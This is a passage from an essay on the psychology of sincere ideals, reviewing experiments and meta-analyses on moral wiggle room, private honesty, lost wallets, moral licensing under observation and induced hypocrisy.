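That seems too harsh. Accepting an even chance of losing the raffle task also means giving something up, and most of the people who used a coin accepted it. Their wish to be fair had a limit, much as Ruth sincerely wants to give the hospital $1,200 but not everything she has. If they endorse that limit, making them fairer would override what they want, but if they regret giving in, they would ask for a stronger resolve. The experimenters didn't find out which was true, because they asked participants how moral their choice had been, not whether they wished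 they had been able to choose differently.

The experiment by Sun and Yang's group tests for overpowered integrity in another way. If people cheat because their good intentions give way, they should cheat more when tired. If they cheat by finding excuses, they should cheat less when too distracted to think of any. Among students in a neutral mood who chose a random draw, 12 of 25 overrode it in the control group, 20 of 27 did so after a tiring exercise, and 3 of 28 did so while trying to remember a string of characters.

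Both predictions were right, so both things may happen. But the increase after the tiring exercise was only borderline significant, and large replication studies testing whether self-control gets used up have found small effects or none. The drop among distracted students was clearer, though they may just have been too busy to question what the computer told them.

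## Comparing what people do when watched and unwatched

Batson's students flipped their coins alone, so we can't tell from his results how differently they would have behaved in front of somebody. To find out, researchers have to compare the same choice with and without an audience. Ruth gives $800 less when there is no dinner. The simplest reading is that the $800 was for her reputation and that something else explains the remaining $1,200.

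The difference between watched and unwatched behavior overstates the role of reputation if an audience also affects people in other ways, such as by reminding them of what they meant to do. It understates that role if people who are alone still act as though somebody might find out.

### How much an audience adds

Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 comparisons of how people behave when observed and unobserved, with 788,164 participants. The behaviours included sharing money in laboratory games, giving blood and voting. People behaved better when observed, but the average correlation was only 0.14. If the two groups are equally large and generosity follows a bell curve, the average observed person is more generous than about 61% of unobserved people, where 50% would mean no effect. Outside the laboratory the correlation was 0.08,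 which corresponds to about 56%.

Results varied a lot between studies. The correlation was 0.25 when participants expected their choices to affect how others would treat them later in the experiment, and 0.12 when they didn't. This is what we would expect if people were protecting their reputations. The correlation was highest, at 0.35, in a dozen studies with onlookers who only watched. That is more puzzling, since an onlooker has less power to reward anyone than a fellow player. But in one of these studies the onlookers stood directly behind the participants, which would make most people self-conscious.

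Imaginary audiences seem to matter less. Bradley and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis in which pictures of watching eyes had no overall effect on generosity. In *No influence of simple moral awareness cues on cheating behaviour*, Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke (2024) had 551 people toss coins at home. Each head earned the participant a lottery ticket, and each tail earned one for UNICEF. Some participants first had to picture 100 needy children watching them. They reported about as many heads as everyone else, and all the groups reported more heads than expected by chance.

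A correlation of 0.14 measures the gap between the watched and unwatched groups relative to the ordinary differences between individuals. We could get the same figure if an audience raised the average gift from $1 to $2 or from $10 to $11, so we can't use it to work out what share of people's generosity is for show.

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner in which 701 people decided on the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt* how to split either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. Someone with €3,000 could give €500 and let the stranger think it was half of €1,000. When the stranger wouldn't learn the total, 7.6% gave exactly €500 out of the €3,000. When the stranger would learn it, 2.6% did. So about one person in twenty gave €500 because the stranger wouldn't know it was less than half.

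Robin Hanson relied on a more striking result, in which thoughts of romance made women more helpful in public but not in private. This would be good evidence of a reputational motive, because kindness alone doesn't explain why they helped more only when others were watching. But in 2015 David Shanks and colleagues reported eight failed attempts, with more than 1,600 participants in total, to reproduce the effects of romantic thoughts on spending and risk-taking. They also found strong signs of selective reporting in the earlier literature. The result about helping comes from the same line of research, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

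### Choosing not to know

Another approach is to keep the choice private and let people avoid finding out how it affects others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) does this with a game in which one player chooses between two payouts for herself and a stranger. In the basic version, option A gives her $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gives them $5 each. According to Spiekermann, 74% of players chose B, although they played only once and never learned who the stranger was.

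In the second version, the player still gets $6 from A and $5 from B, but she doesn't know which of two equally likely situations she is in:

| Situation | A pays player / stranger | B pays player / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Their interests conflict | $6 / $1 | $5 / $5 |
| Their interests agree | $6 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

She can find out for free by clicking a button. Anyone who wants a fair outcome should click, because she might learn that she can take the $6 without hurting anybody. But 44% of players didn't click, and 86% of those took A. Among players who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took A. These rates imply that about half of all players would choose fairly when interests conflict, compared with 74% when everyone knows the payoffs from the start.

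The 44% figure probably overstates how many people hide behind ignorance. In the basic version, 26% took the $6 knowing exactly what it did to the stranger, and people like that have no reason to click because the information wouldn't change their choice. The fall in fair choices is a better measure of how many people hide behind ignorance. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments of this type with 6,531 participants. In these, 40% avoided the information, but altruistic choices fell by only 15.6 percentage points compared with when participants received it automatically. So perhaps one person in six acts fairly when she knows the facts but selfishly when she can avoid knowing them.

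These people could be worried about the experimenter's opinion. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the game under double-blind conditions, which stop experimenters from linking choices to individuals, and confirmed the original findings. That leaves the player's opinion of herself. If she clicks, finds a conflict and takes the $6, she knows that she left a stranger with $1 to gain a dollar. If she doesn't click, she can tell herself that she may have done no harm, so a player who only wants to feel fair has a reason not to click.

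More charitably, Spiekermann suggests that some players sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they don't know the consequences. Their ideal would then be genuine, but narrower than its wording. However, he also argues that people ought to look for relevant facts when it is easy to do so. The players could learn the consequences in a second by clicking a free button, so the belief that uncertainty excuses them is at least very convenient.

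Other players may not be paying attention. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) think that inattention and similar limits may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. In the 14 studies they compare, between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, and fewer did so when they had to choose ignorance actively instead of getting it by default. Inattention could produce that pattern, but so could self-deception, since it's harder to overlook your own evasion when you have to select "don't tell me". Grossman and Hua also report that people readily click the button when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish, which they wouldn't do if they simply hadn't noticed it.

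Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that researchers have conflated several explanations. People may expect others to think less badly of them, believe that the norm has changed, or expect to feel less guilty. Only the first concerns reputation in the ordinary sense. Guilt is harder to classify, because someone who expects to feel guilty about being unfair may care about fairness and still want to avoid the feeling.

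Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people act fairly in the basic game mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. That seems right for people who act less fairly when they can stay ignorant. However, 56% of the players clicked to find out whether there was a conflict, and three quarters of those who found one gave up the dollar. They chose to learn something that could only make them worse off, so their wish to be fair doesn't look like an illusion.

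### Honesty that nobody can check

If people valued honesty only for their reputation, they would lie freely when nobody could catch them. Economists often test this by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. As with Batson's coin, they can estimate how much people lied overall but can't tell who lied.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines data from 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It puts all the reports on one scale, where the average would be 0 if everybody told the truth and 1 if everybody claimed the highest prize. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a coin toss, that score would mean that 62% of people claimed to have won and, by the same formula as before, that 23% of the losers cheated.

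The potential gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, but its size barely affected how much people lied. They also didn't lie more with practice. In experiments where people reported many coin tosses in a row, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than one in 20 always claimed the winning side.

We can't conclude that three quarters of people are honest, because many liars don't claim the highest prize. In almost all the experiments with a six-sided die, more than a sixth of participants reported the second-highest number. Some of them may have thought that a 6 would look suspicious. If so, they were managing their reputations even though nobody could check their rolls.

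Abeler and colleagues tested this by varying what the experimenter could see. In one condition, 155 people drew a numbered chip from an envelope and reported the number. In the other, 133 people drew a number on a computer that recorded it, and were asked to take that many pound coins from an envelope. They had chosen their own desks and left without meeting the experimenter, who could later see that someone at a particular desk had lied, but not who. People lied considerably less in this condition, so they seemed to mind someone knowing about the lie even if that person couldn't identify them. But they may also have lied less because taking coins they hadn't won felt more like stealing than writing down a false number would.

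To explain all this, Abeler and colleagues compared a large number of models and could not rule out two of them. In both, people want to be honest and also want to be seen as honest. A simple version gives a person who reports the number $r$ a satisfaction of

$$r \;-\; c\,L \;-\; \theta\,\Lambda(r)$$

Here $L$ is 1 if she lied and 0 if she didn't, and $c$ is how much she dislikes lying. $\Lambda(r)$ is the share of people reporting $r$ who are lying, and $\theta$ is how much she minds being suspected. Abeler and colleagues set $c$ at 3 for everyone and let $\theta$ vary evenly between 0 and 12. The model then predicts that 37% of people who report a 6 are lying, that 15% of those who report a 5 are, and that nobody who reports a lower number is.

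Suppose someone rolls a 1. Telling the truth is worth 1 to her. If she hardly cares about suspicion, with $\theta = 2$, claiming a 6 is worth 6 − 3 − (2 × 0.37), or about 2.3, so she claims a 6. If $\theta = 6$, a 6 is worth only 0.8 and the less suspicious 5 is worth 1.1, so she claims a 5. If $\theta = 10$, both lies are worth less than the truth, so she admits to the 1. Now suppose she rolls a 3. Claiming a 6 would gain her 3, but lying would lose her 3, so she tells the truth even if she doesn't mind suspicion at all.

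In this model, the same person can be honest for the sake of her reputation when she rolls a 1 and for another reason when she rolls a 3. The predicted reports fit the real ones quite well. A version in which people care only about avoiding suspicion fits badly, partly because such people have no reason to care what they really rolled.

The numbers are only an illustration, and $c$ stands for several possible motives. Abeler and colleagues mention moral or religious reasons, concern for one's self-image, and reluctance to defy whoever asked for the information. The experiments are therefore good evidence that something besides other people's opinions keeps most people from lying as much as they could, but they don't establish that it is an ideal of honesty.

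### The lost wallets

Unlike people in a laboratory, the participants in the largest field experiment on honesty didn't know that researchers were studying their behaviour. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant would walk up to the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, give an employee the wallet, say he had found it around the corner and was in a hurry, and leave. The wallets were transparent card cases that held a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

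Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The researchers then tried a larger sum, $94.15, in the United States, Britain and Poland, where employees reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one. Only 18% of a sample of 299 people and 29% of 279 leading academic economists predicted that more money would lead to more reports. On average, the 299 people predicted that Americans would report 73% of the wallets without money but only 55% of those with the most, and the economists also expected the fullest wallets to be reported slightly less often than the others.

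Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain why money made employees more likely to return the wallets. The pattern didn't depend on whether other people or security cameras were present, or on how strict an American state's lost-property law was. The researchers also collected some of the wallets and got back more than 98% of the money, so employees weren't returning the wallet and keeping the cash. But the employees were still partly observed, since a stranger had just handed them the wallet at their workplace. Scientific American notes that the study doesn't show what passersby do with wallets they find on the street.

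In the same three countries, employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report a wallet that contained money but no key than one that contained both. The key made the loss worse for the owner without making the wallet more tempting to employees, who had no use for it, so some employees must have cared about the owner's loss.

The effect of the money is harder to interpret. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it contained. Cohn and colleagues infer that employees wanted to avoid seeing themselves as thieves. Mandeville would call this pride. Smith might answer that not wanting to be a thief is a large part of honesty, and that it matters whether the employee would have been just as happy to steal the money and forget about it.

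The wallet results can also be reconciled with the experiments on ignorance, because the employees could not avoid the facts. They could see the money through the plastic, and they had the owner's name and address. Players in the game could choose not to learn the facts, and some did.

### Habits learned in public

The wallet and dice experiments show that people are often honest when they have little to fear from others. But they may have learned to behave that way in situations where they did have something to fear. Jordan and Rand, in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that people assume, as a rule of thumb, that their reputation is usually at stake. This is sensible because others often do find out what we did, and working out the odds every time would be tiresome and risky. People who follow the rule will also behave well in a private cubicle, where their reputation isn't at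 stake. Their good behavior there would then be a habit carried over from public life, and wouldn't prove that they were sincere.

Across the experiments in *Signaling when no one is watching*, 8,440 participants anonymously reported how outraged they were by somebody else's selfishness. Some of them also had a chance to share money with a third person. In public, sharing can show that we are trustworthy, so people who can share have less need to show it through outrage. In an anonymous experiment neither would impress anybody, yet participants reported more outrage when they couldn't share. They seem to have felt the emotion that would have helped their reputation if anyone had been watching.

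This is a clever way to detect a reputational motive in private. But the participants were reacting to other people's selfishness, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about whether private honesty or generosity works the same way. They also don't show how much private virtue would remain without the habit.

If people stay honest only because they wrongly assume that someone may be checking, they should lie more once they have had time to notice that nobody is, or once the mistake costs them more money. Abeler and colleagues found neither effect, at least for gains of up to $50. That counts against a simple mistake, but it doesn't rule out a deeper habit, like that of the man who finishes every meal even when he knows he is eating alone and thinks the rule is silly.

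To separate habit from endorsement, a researcher would have to make people aware of the habit and let them drop it in private. Participants could privately toss a coin 20 times and write down the results, with a payment for each head reported. Half would then read a short note explaining that nobody can link their reports to them, that people often carry public habits into private situations, and how much they would earn by claiming 20 heads. The other half would read something irrelevant. Everyone would then fill in a new form, and only that form would count.

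If people in the first group had been honest out of a habit they didn't endorse, that group should now claim more heads than the second. If they endorse honesty, the two groups should report about the same number. Everyone has to fill in the new form, so nobody can seem honest just by doing nothing. The main risk is that participants take the explanation as permission to lie, as critics think Batson's participants did with his instructions. The researcher could therefore give a third group the same facts about anonymity and money without mentioning habits, and see whether mentioning them makes a difference.

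Like most experiments on private honesty, this one would show how groups behave. To learn about a particular person, researchers need to observe her in several situations. *Wigglers and the Willing* describes a method in which the same person divides money between herself and someone else, then between two other people, and then in a way that lets her plausibly deny having been selfish. If she is fair in the first division and selfish in the last, she is probably using the excuse. If she is equally fair in both, she could still be acting from habit, so it would be worth giving her the explanation and the second form.

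## Checking whether good deeds excuse later bad ones

We may be able to learn something about people's motives from what they do right after a good deed. If Anna puts $20 in a collection box while her friends watch, they will think she is generous, and she can probably walk past the next box without losing much of their goodwill. Someone who gives in order to help doesn't have that reason to stop, because the first gift doesn't reduce the second cause's need for money.

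Moral licensing means acting less morally after a good deed than one would have without it. In moral consistency, a good deed instead makes further good behaviour more likely. On the simplest reading, licensing suggests that people wanted credit, while consistency suggests that they wanted to be good.

One problem with this reading is that sincere people also run out of money. When another charity writes to Ruth in December, she may refuse because she has already given the $2,000 a year that she thinks is right. Rumen Iliev, who worked on one of the best-known licensing studies, makes a similar point in Live Science's *Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance*, saying that people who put all their time, effort and money into good deeds couldn't function. Later behaviour that doesn't draw on the same budget is therefore more informative. For example, Ruth doesn't need money to report her expenses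 honestly. If she pads them the day after giving to a hospital because she feels she has earned it, her limited budget is no excuse.

### The two best-known experiments

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, gave 202 Princeton undergraduates an anonymous survey. One group first marked five sexist statements about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart, as right or wrong. A second group judged the same statements reworded to say "some women", which made them harder to reject, and a third group skipped this part. On average, the first group rejected 4.15 of the five statements and the second group rejected 2.49.

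All the students then imagined managing a small cement company that needed someone to negotiate with foremen and building contractors. They rated whether the job suited one gender better, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better for men. Men who had judged the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the milder ones and 4.6 for men who had seen neither. Women averaged about 4.4 in all three groups. Another 39 men read the statements but rated only how ambiguous they were, and their job ratings did not differ by which version they read. The chance to reject sexism, rather than exposure to it, therefore seems to have caused the effect.

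The second well-known study is *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, 2009). Students wrote a short story about themselves using a list of words that were flattering (such as "caring" and "generous"), unflattering (such as "greedy" and "selfish") or neutral (such as "book" and "keys"). They could then donate to charity. Those with the flattering words gave one fifth as much as those with the unflattering ones.

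That ratio exaggerates the case for licensing, because students who had just described themselves as greedy may have given extra to make up for it. Comparison with the neutral group is fairer. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, put the difference from that group at 0.62 standard deviations. The difference was 0.59 in another of the original experiments, where students imagined running a factory and decided how often to switch on its pollution filters. These are medium-sized effects, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.1 to 1.3, so both results are compatible with no licensing.

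### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two ways a good deed might license a bad one, and *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference. In one, people earn moral credits by doing good and use them to offset misdeeds, which they still regard as wrong. Similarly, a traveller might buy carbon offsets before a flight, though the flight itself pollutes just as much as it would have without them.

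Moral credentials instead change what the later act seems to mean. Xiao and colleagues mention an observation that staff at restaurants with a dress code were more likely to turn away a badly dressed Black couple if they had already turned away a white couple for the same reason. The earlier refusal presumably made them more confident that the later one would look fair, not racist.

Using moral credits to excuse a misdeed is hard to reconcile with a sincere ideal, at least if the ideal covers the misdeed. Being generous last week doesn't bring someone who wants to be honest any closer to honesty. Relying on moral credentials can be more innocent. A manager who wants to be fair may worry that his preference for a male candidate comes from prejudice, and if he chose a woman for the previous job, he has some evidence that it doesn't. He may be wrong, but he isn't treating the earlier choice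 as permission to discriminate. Monin and Miller thought that credentials freed people to say what they believed about the job. If so, the men who gave more neutral answers were partly managing how they looked, but that doesn't show that they had no wish to be fair.

People who collect credentials in advance are harder to defend. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) told participants that they would soon do something that could appear racist, such as declining to hire a Black candidate. These participants first tried to establish that they weren't racist. They resemble Smith's man who bribes the judges in his own lawsuit, because they wanted a favourable verdict whatever they were about to do.

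### How the effect shrank

The first serious doubts came when Blanken and her colleagues repeated the story-writing study with 105 and then 150 Dutch students, and with 940 Americans online. People who wrote flattering stories gave and cooperated about as much as people who wrote neutral ones. Combining these three studies with the two original experiments produced an average licensing effect of 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

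About half of the participants hadn't followed the instructions. Some wrote about another person, and one used the right words but described herself negatively, as "neither a very caring nor compassionate individual". But in the two student samples, leaving these people out made no difference.

The literature as a whole still seemed to support the effect. In 2015 Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.31, and Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, got 0.32 from 106 effects. But journals have tended to publish significant results, and a small study can reach significance only if its effect happens to be large. Averaging the published studies will then show an effect above zero even if there is no real effect.

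Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, first had to correct some mistakes. In one case Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered an effect of about 0.5 as more than 3, because the original article had mislabelled a column of figures. With the data cleaned and duplicates merged, 76 effects remained and the average was 0.27. Kuper and Bott then corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first fits a line through the studies:

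$$d_i = b_0 + b_1\,SE_i + e_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the effect in study $i$, $SE_i$ is its standard error, which is larger for smaller studies, and $e_i$ is the difference between the study's effect and the line. The intercept $b_0$ is the effect we would expect from a study so large that its standard error was zero. Suppose small studies with a standard error of 0.3 average an effect of 0.5, while larger ones with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.2. The line through these two points predicts an effect of only 0.05 at a standard error of zero. This method gave an estimate of −0.05 for the licensing studies, or no licensing.

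The second method estimates how likely a study with a non-significant result was to be published, and adjusts the average accordingly. The adjusted average was 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

Large new studies indicate that the true effect is small. Several laboratories jointly repeated Monin and Miller's cement-company study with 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 for the men in the original. Xiao and colleagues repeated another of Monin and Miller's experiments with 932 Americans online. Participants first chose among five job applicants, the best of whom was a white man, a white woman or a Black man. Having a Black man as the best applicant made almost no difference to whether participants later thought a white officer would better suit a hostile small-town police force. Having a woman as the best applicant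 made them less inclined to favour a man for the cement job, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is consistent with having chosen a woman earlier.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) repeated studies with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. They drew the studies at random from those that could run online, to avoid choosing only ones they already distrusted. In the original studies, 73% of the findings had shown licensing. Of the 25 findings in the replications, two showed licensing (one of them only marginally), five showed consistency, and 18 showed neither. The typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in its replication.

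### What kind of later behaviour changes

Rose Ferguson and colleagues thought the earlier meta-analyses were also flawed because they included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024), they added studies with the same structure from other fields, for a total of 217 effects and 31,242 participants. They found reliable licensing, with an effect of 0.25, only where researchers measured later bad behaviour, such as cheating. A previous good deed didn't reliably reduce later good behaviour, such as donations.

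This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were just running out of money or time. Someone on a limited budget should give less after giving, but has no reason to cheat more. So if the 0.25 is real, it looks more like spending moral credits, or at least relaxing a standard. But one of the best-known findings of this kind hasn't replicated. In the original experiment, people who had shopped for environmentally friendly products stole more money afterwards, while Kuper and Bott report that a later set of studies with 1,274 participants found no licensing.

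Ferguson and colleagues found reliable consistency only in studies of the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which a small request precedes a larger one. For example, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to give blood. The average effect was 0.44, larger than the licensing effect. A bad deed also made people behave better afterwards, with an effect of 0.27, but we can learn little about sincerity from this because people who regret what they did and people who worry about their reputation will both want to make amends.

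### When somebody is watching

Even if the average effect is small or absent, licensing could still occur under some conditions. If licensing is about reputation, the most important condition should be whether anybody can see the good deed.

Suppose generous people give on 80% of occasions and stingy people on 20%, and Anna's friends start out thinking it 50% likely that she is generous. If she gives, their confidence rises to 80%, and if she refuses, it falls to 20%, a difference of 60 percentage points. After that first gift, a second would raise their confidence to 94%, while a refusal would return it to 50%, a difference of 44 points. If she values each percentage point at 0.1 and each gift costs her 5, she gains 6 − 5 = 1 by giving the first time but would lose 5 − 4.4 = 0.6 by giving again, so she stops after one gift.

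If Anna mainly wants to impress other people, she has no reason to give when nobody is watching, because neither gift would help her reputation. She gives nothing either time, so there is no drop to observe. But if she mainly wants to impress herself, she should feel entitled to relax even after a secret gift, because she knows she gave it. Comparing licensing with and without an audience is therefore a way to distinguish a wish for other people's approval from a wish for a flattering self-image.

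Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, made this comparison with 115 experiments and 21,770 participants. Two people independently rated how far others could see what the participants did. People alone in a room or online counted as unobserved, and people who gave their answers directly to an experimenter counted as observed. People who merely shared a room with others fell in between. Some studies didn't report enough detail to classify. The rest gave these results, in standard deviations:

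| Could others see what participants did? | Effects | Participants | Average licensing | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Partly, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

So licensing appears to have a medium-sized effect in front of an audience and none without one. Rotella and colleagues suggest that keeping a good reputation takes less than earning one, so people who have just impressed somebody can behave slightly worse without losing it. They add that people needn't calculate this consciously. They also think the audience's role explains why so many recent replications failed, since researchers had moved their experiments online, where nobody is watching.

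This favours a reputational account and fits what is known about audiences. But the last row of the table rests on only 11 effects, with about 50 participants each, compared with about 220 for each unobserved effect. Small studies are the most likely to overestimate effects, and no method can correct for that very precisely with only 11 effects. The interval around the 0.51 estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues calculate that someone who was 50% confident of an effect under observation should now be 90% confident. When they varied the assumptions behind the calculation, five of six versions still supported an effect, with estimates between 0.22 and 0.47.

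Moving the studies online also can't explain all the failed replications. Blanken and her colleagues ran their first two studies in a laboratory with pen and paper, much like the original, and found no moral licensing either.

### Differences between studies

The 115 experiments were not randomly assigned to have an audience. Those with one may also have used different tasks or come from laboratories with different practices, and either could explain the larger effect. Rotella and colleagues adjusted for whether a study was online and whether it was published, and the difference remained. But they could adjust only for what they had recorded, and they acknowledge that their results are correlational.

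Comparisons between cultures, for example, can mislead. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch expected more licensing where morality is more central to people's identity. In surveys they cite, 44% of Thais, 33% of Americans and 6% of Germans called unselfishness an important quality to teach children, so Thais would seem particularly prone to licensing. But according to Ferguson and colleagues, the 2017 analysis found licensing in North America and Western Europe, and consistency in Southeast Asia, where there were only five studies.

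In the larger collection, seven Asian effects again averaged out to consistency (−0.36), as did three British ones (−0.45). The rest of Europe showed licensing (0.15) and didn't differ reliably from North America (0.26). It would be odd if the British resembled Asians in this respect but differed from the French and Germans. Rotella and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that studies from one country often come from the same few laboratories using the same methods. They conclude that the cultural differences aren't meaningful, which seems right. The same caution should apply to observation, though the case there is stronger because the researchers preregistered their prediction.

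An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning participants to do either a good deed or something neutral, and to do both that and a later task either alone or in front of an experimenter. The four groups would then differ only by chance in everything else, including unrecorded traits. If the true difference between licensing with and without an audience is 0.5, an experiment with about 500 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Rotella and colleagues mention only one earlier study that tested reputation directly, and it was too small.

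A useful additional group would have a stranger replace the observer after the good deed. The stranger doesn't know about the deed, so a reputational account predicts that the licence disappears. The later task also needs to leave everyone room to behave worse. People behave somewhat better when watched, so unobserved participants may already be acting about as selfishly as the task allows. A good deed then couldn't make them behave any worse, and licensing would seem to need an audience even if it doesn't.

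Some existing evidence counts against the reputation explanation. In Monin and Miller's third experiment, people with credentials voiced a politically incorrect opinion more freely even when their audience didn't know about the credentials. That would suggest a private licence, but Kuper and Bott list the sample as 21 people. The foot-in-the-door studies are a bigger problem for the explanation. People who agree to a request usually have an audience, the person who asked, yet they go on to be more helpful. Perhaps refusing a second request would look inconsistent to the person who made the first. That is plausible, but then a wish for approval can produce consistency as well as licensing, so consistency is weak evidence that people mean their ideals.

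### One person's record

Suppose licensing in front of an audience is real and amounts to half a standard deviation. If we picked two people who were being observed, one who had just done a good deed and one who hadn't, the first would behave worse about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the deed made no difference. A recent good deed would therefore be weak evidence about how an individual will behave.

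We can learn even less from a single lapse. If Ruth does a colleague a favour in the morning and overstates her working hours in the afternoon, she may be using up moral credit from the favour, or she may overstate her hours every day. To tell whether the favour licensed the lapse, we would have to know what she would have done without it, which we can't observe. Experimenters get around this problem by comparing groups. To make a similar comparison for Ruth, we would need many mornings on which chance decided whether she did a favour in public, in secret or not at all, and an accurate record of how she reported her hours each afternoon.

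If she overstated her hours mainly after public favours, she is probably honest at other times partly to look good to her colleagues. She might still sincerely want to be honest up to a point, just as she would still give the hospital $1,200 of her $2,000 if it stopped thanking donors. If she overstated her hours just as much after secret favours, that would suggest that she wants to think well of herself and is too easily satisfied.

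If the favours made no difference, she could be sincere, but there are other possible explanations. Sachdeva suggests in National Geographic's *Our moral thermostat* that licensing fades as good deeds such as recycling become routine, and that people who hold themselves to loftier standards are less prone to it. So a steady record may reflect a high ideal or just a habit. It may also reflect how someone thinks about ethics. PsyPost's *Do-gooder or ne'er-do-well* describes research by Gert Cornelissen and colleagues in which people who judge actions by their results tended to balance good deeds against bad ones, while people who judge by principle tended to be consistent, even in behaving badly. Someone who craves approval may also behave steadily because she never feels she has earned enough of it to relax.

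None of these patterns would show whether Ruth is content with her behavior. To find out, somebody would have to show her the record and ask whether she wanted to behave differently.

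## Confronting people with the gap, and offering to bind them to the ideal

Around 1990 the psychologist Elliot Aronson and his colleagues tried to get American students to use condoms. Most of the students already thought they should, so there was little point in persuading them. Instead, the researchers had them urge other people to use condoms and then recall the times they hadn't used one themselves. Psychologists call this procedure induced hypocrisy.

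Someone who notices that she doesn't do what she recommends can change her behaviour, drop the ideal or find an excuse. Her choice is some evidence for or against her sincerity.

### The condom and shower experiments

Aronson, Fried and Stone published the first experiment in 1991. Eighty students wrote a short speech about AIDS and condoms from a list of facts. Half delivered it to a video camera, believing high-school students would see the tape, while the others only rehearsed it to themselves. Half of each group also described times they had failed to use a condom, so only one of the four groups both spoke on camera and recalled such failures.

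That group showed the largest gap between how often they said they had used condoms and how often they intended to. But the students reported their past use after the procedure, and their answers differed a lot between groups. Those who had just described their lapses may have recalled using condoms less often, which would widen the gap even if their intentions were the same.

Stone, Aronson and colleagues then gave 72 students a chance to buy condoms at a large discount. Of those who had both preached and recalled their lapses, 83% bought some, a significantly larger share than in any of the other three groups. Ninety days later, however, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they reported using condoms. A later study asked 171 students about their sexual behaviour before the procedure and again a month after it. It also found no larger drop in risk among those who had faced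 their own hypocrisy. More than a quarter of these students had never had intercourse, though, so they can't have had much reason to feel hypocritical.

Researchers can't observe condom use, so Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues studied showers instead in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (1992). They approached 80 women leaving a university swimming pool in California during a drought. An experimenter posing as a member of the campus water office asked some of them questions such as whether they always kept their showers as short as possible, and all of them admitted that they didn't. She asked others to print their names on a flyer that urged people to take shorter showers and ended "If I can do it, so can you!" A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. A second experimenter, showering nearby, timed all the women's showers.

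Women who both answered the questions and signed the flyer showered for 221 seconds on average, compared with 302 seconds for those who did neither. The difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation, but this is a rough estimate because each group had only 20 women. Those who did only one averaged between 240 and 250 seconds, which didn't differ reliably from either figure. In each of the three groups that did one or both, 14 of 20 women turned the water off while soaping, compared with 7 of 20 in the group that did neither. So a reminder or a pledge alone may produce much of the effect.

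Aronson explains this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs clash. He thinks it is strongest when one of the beliefs is about oneself. Most people believe they have integrity, and it is hard to keep believing that after telling schoolchildren to do something one often doesn't do. They have just argued for the standard in public and can't easily drop it, so they change their behaviour.

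### How much people change, and for how long

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies. Induced hypocrisy strengthened people's intentions to follow the standard and made them more likely to follow it. The results also suggested that recalling lapses could be enough, without advocating the standard first. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether people felt any, so the central step in the dissonance explanation remains uncertain.

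A later analysis of 35 studies found moderate effects when the first step strongly emphasized the standard, and weak or non-significant effects when it didn't. Much of this evidence concerns intentions, and *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a minority of studies measure behaviour. This seriously limits the evidence here, because stating an intention is nearly as easy as professing an ideal.

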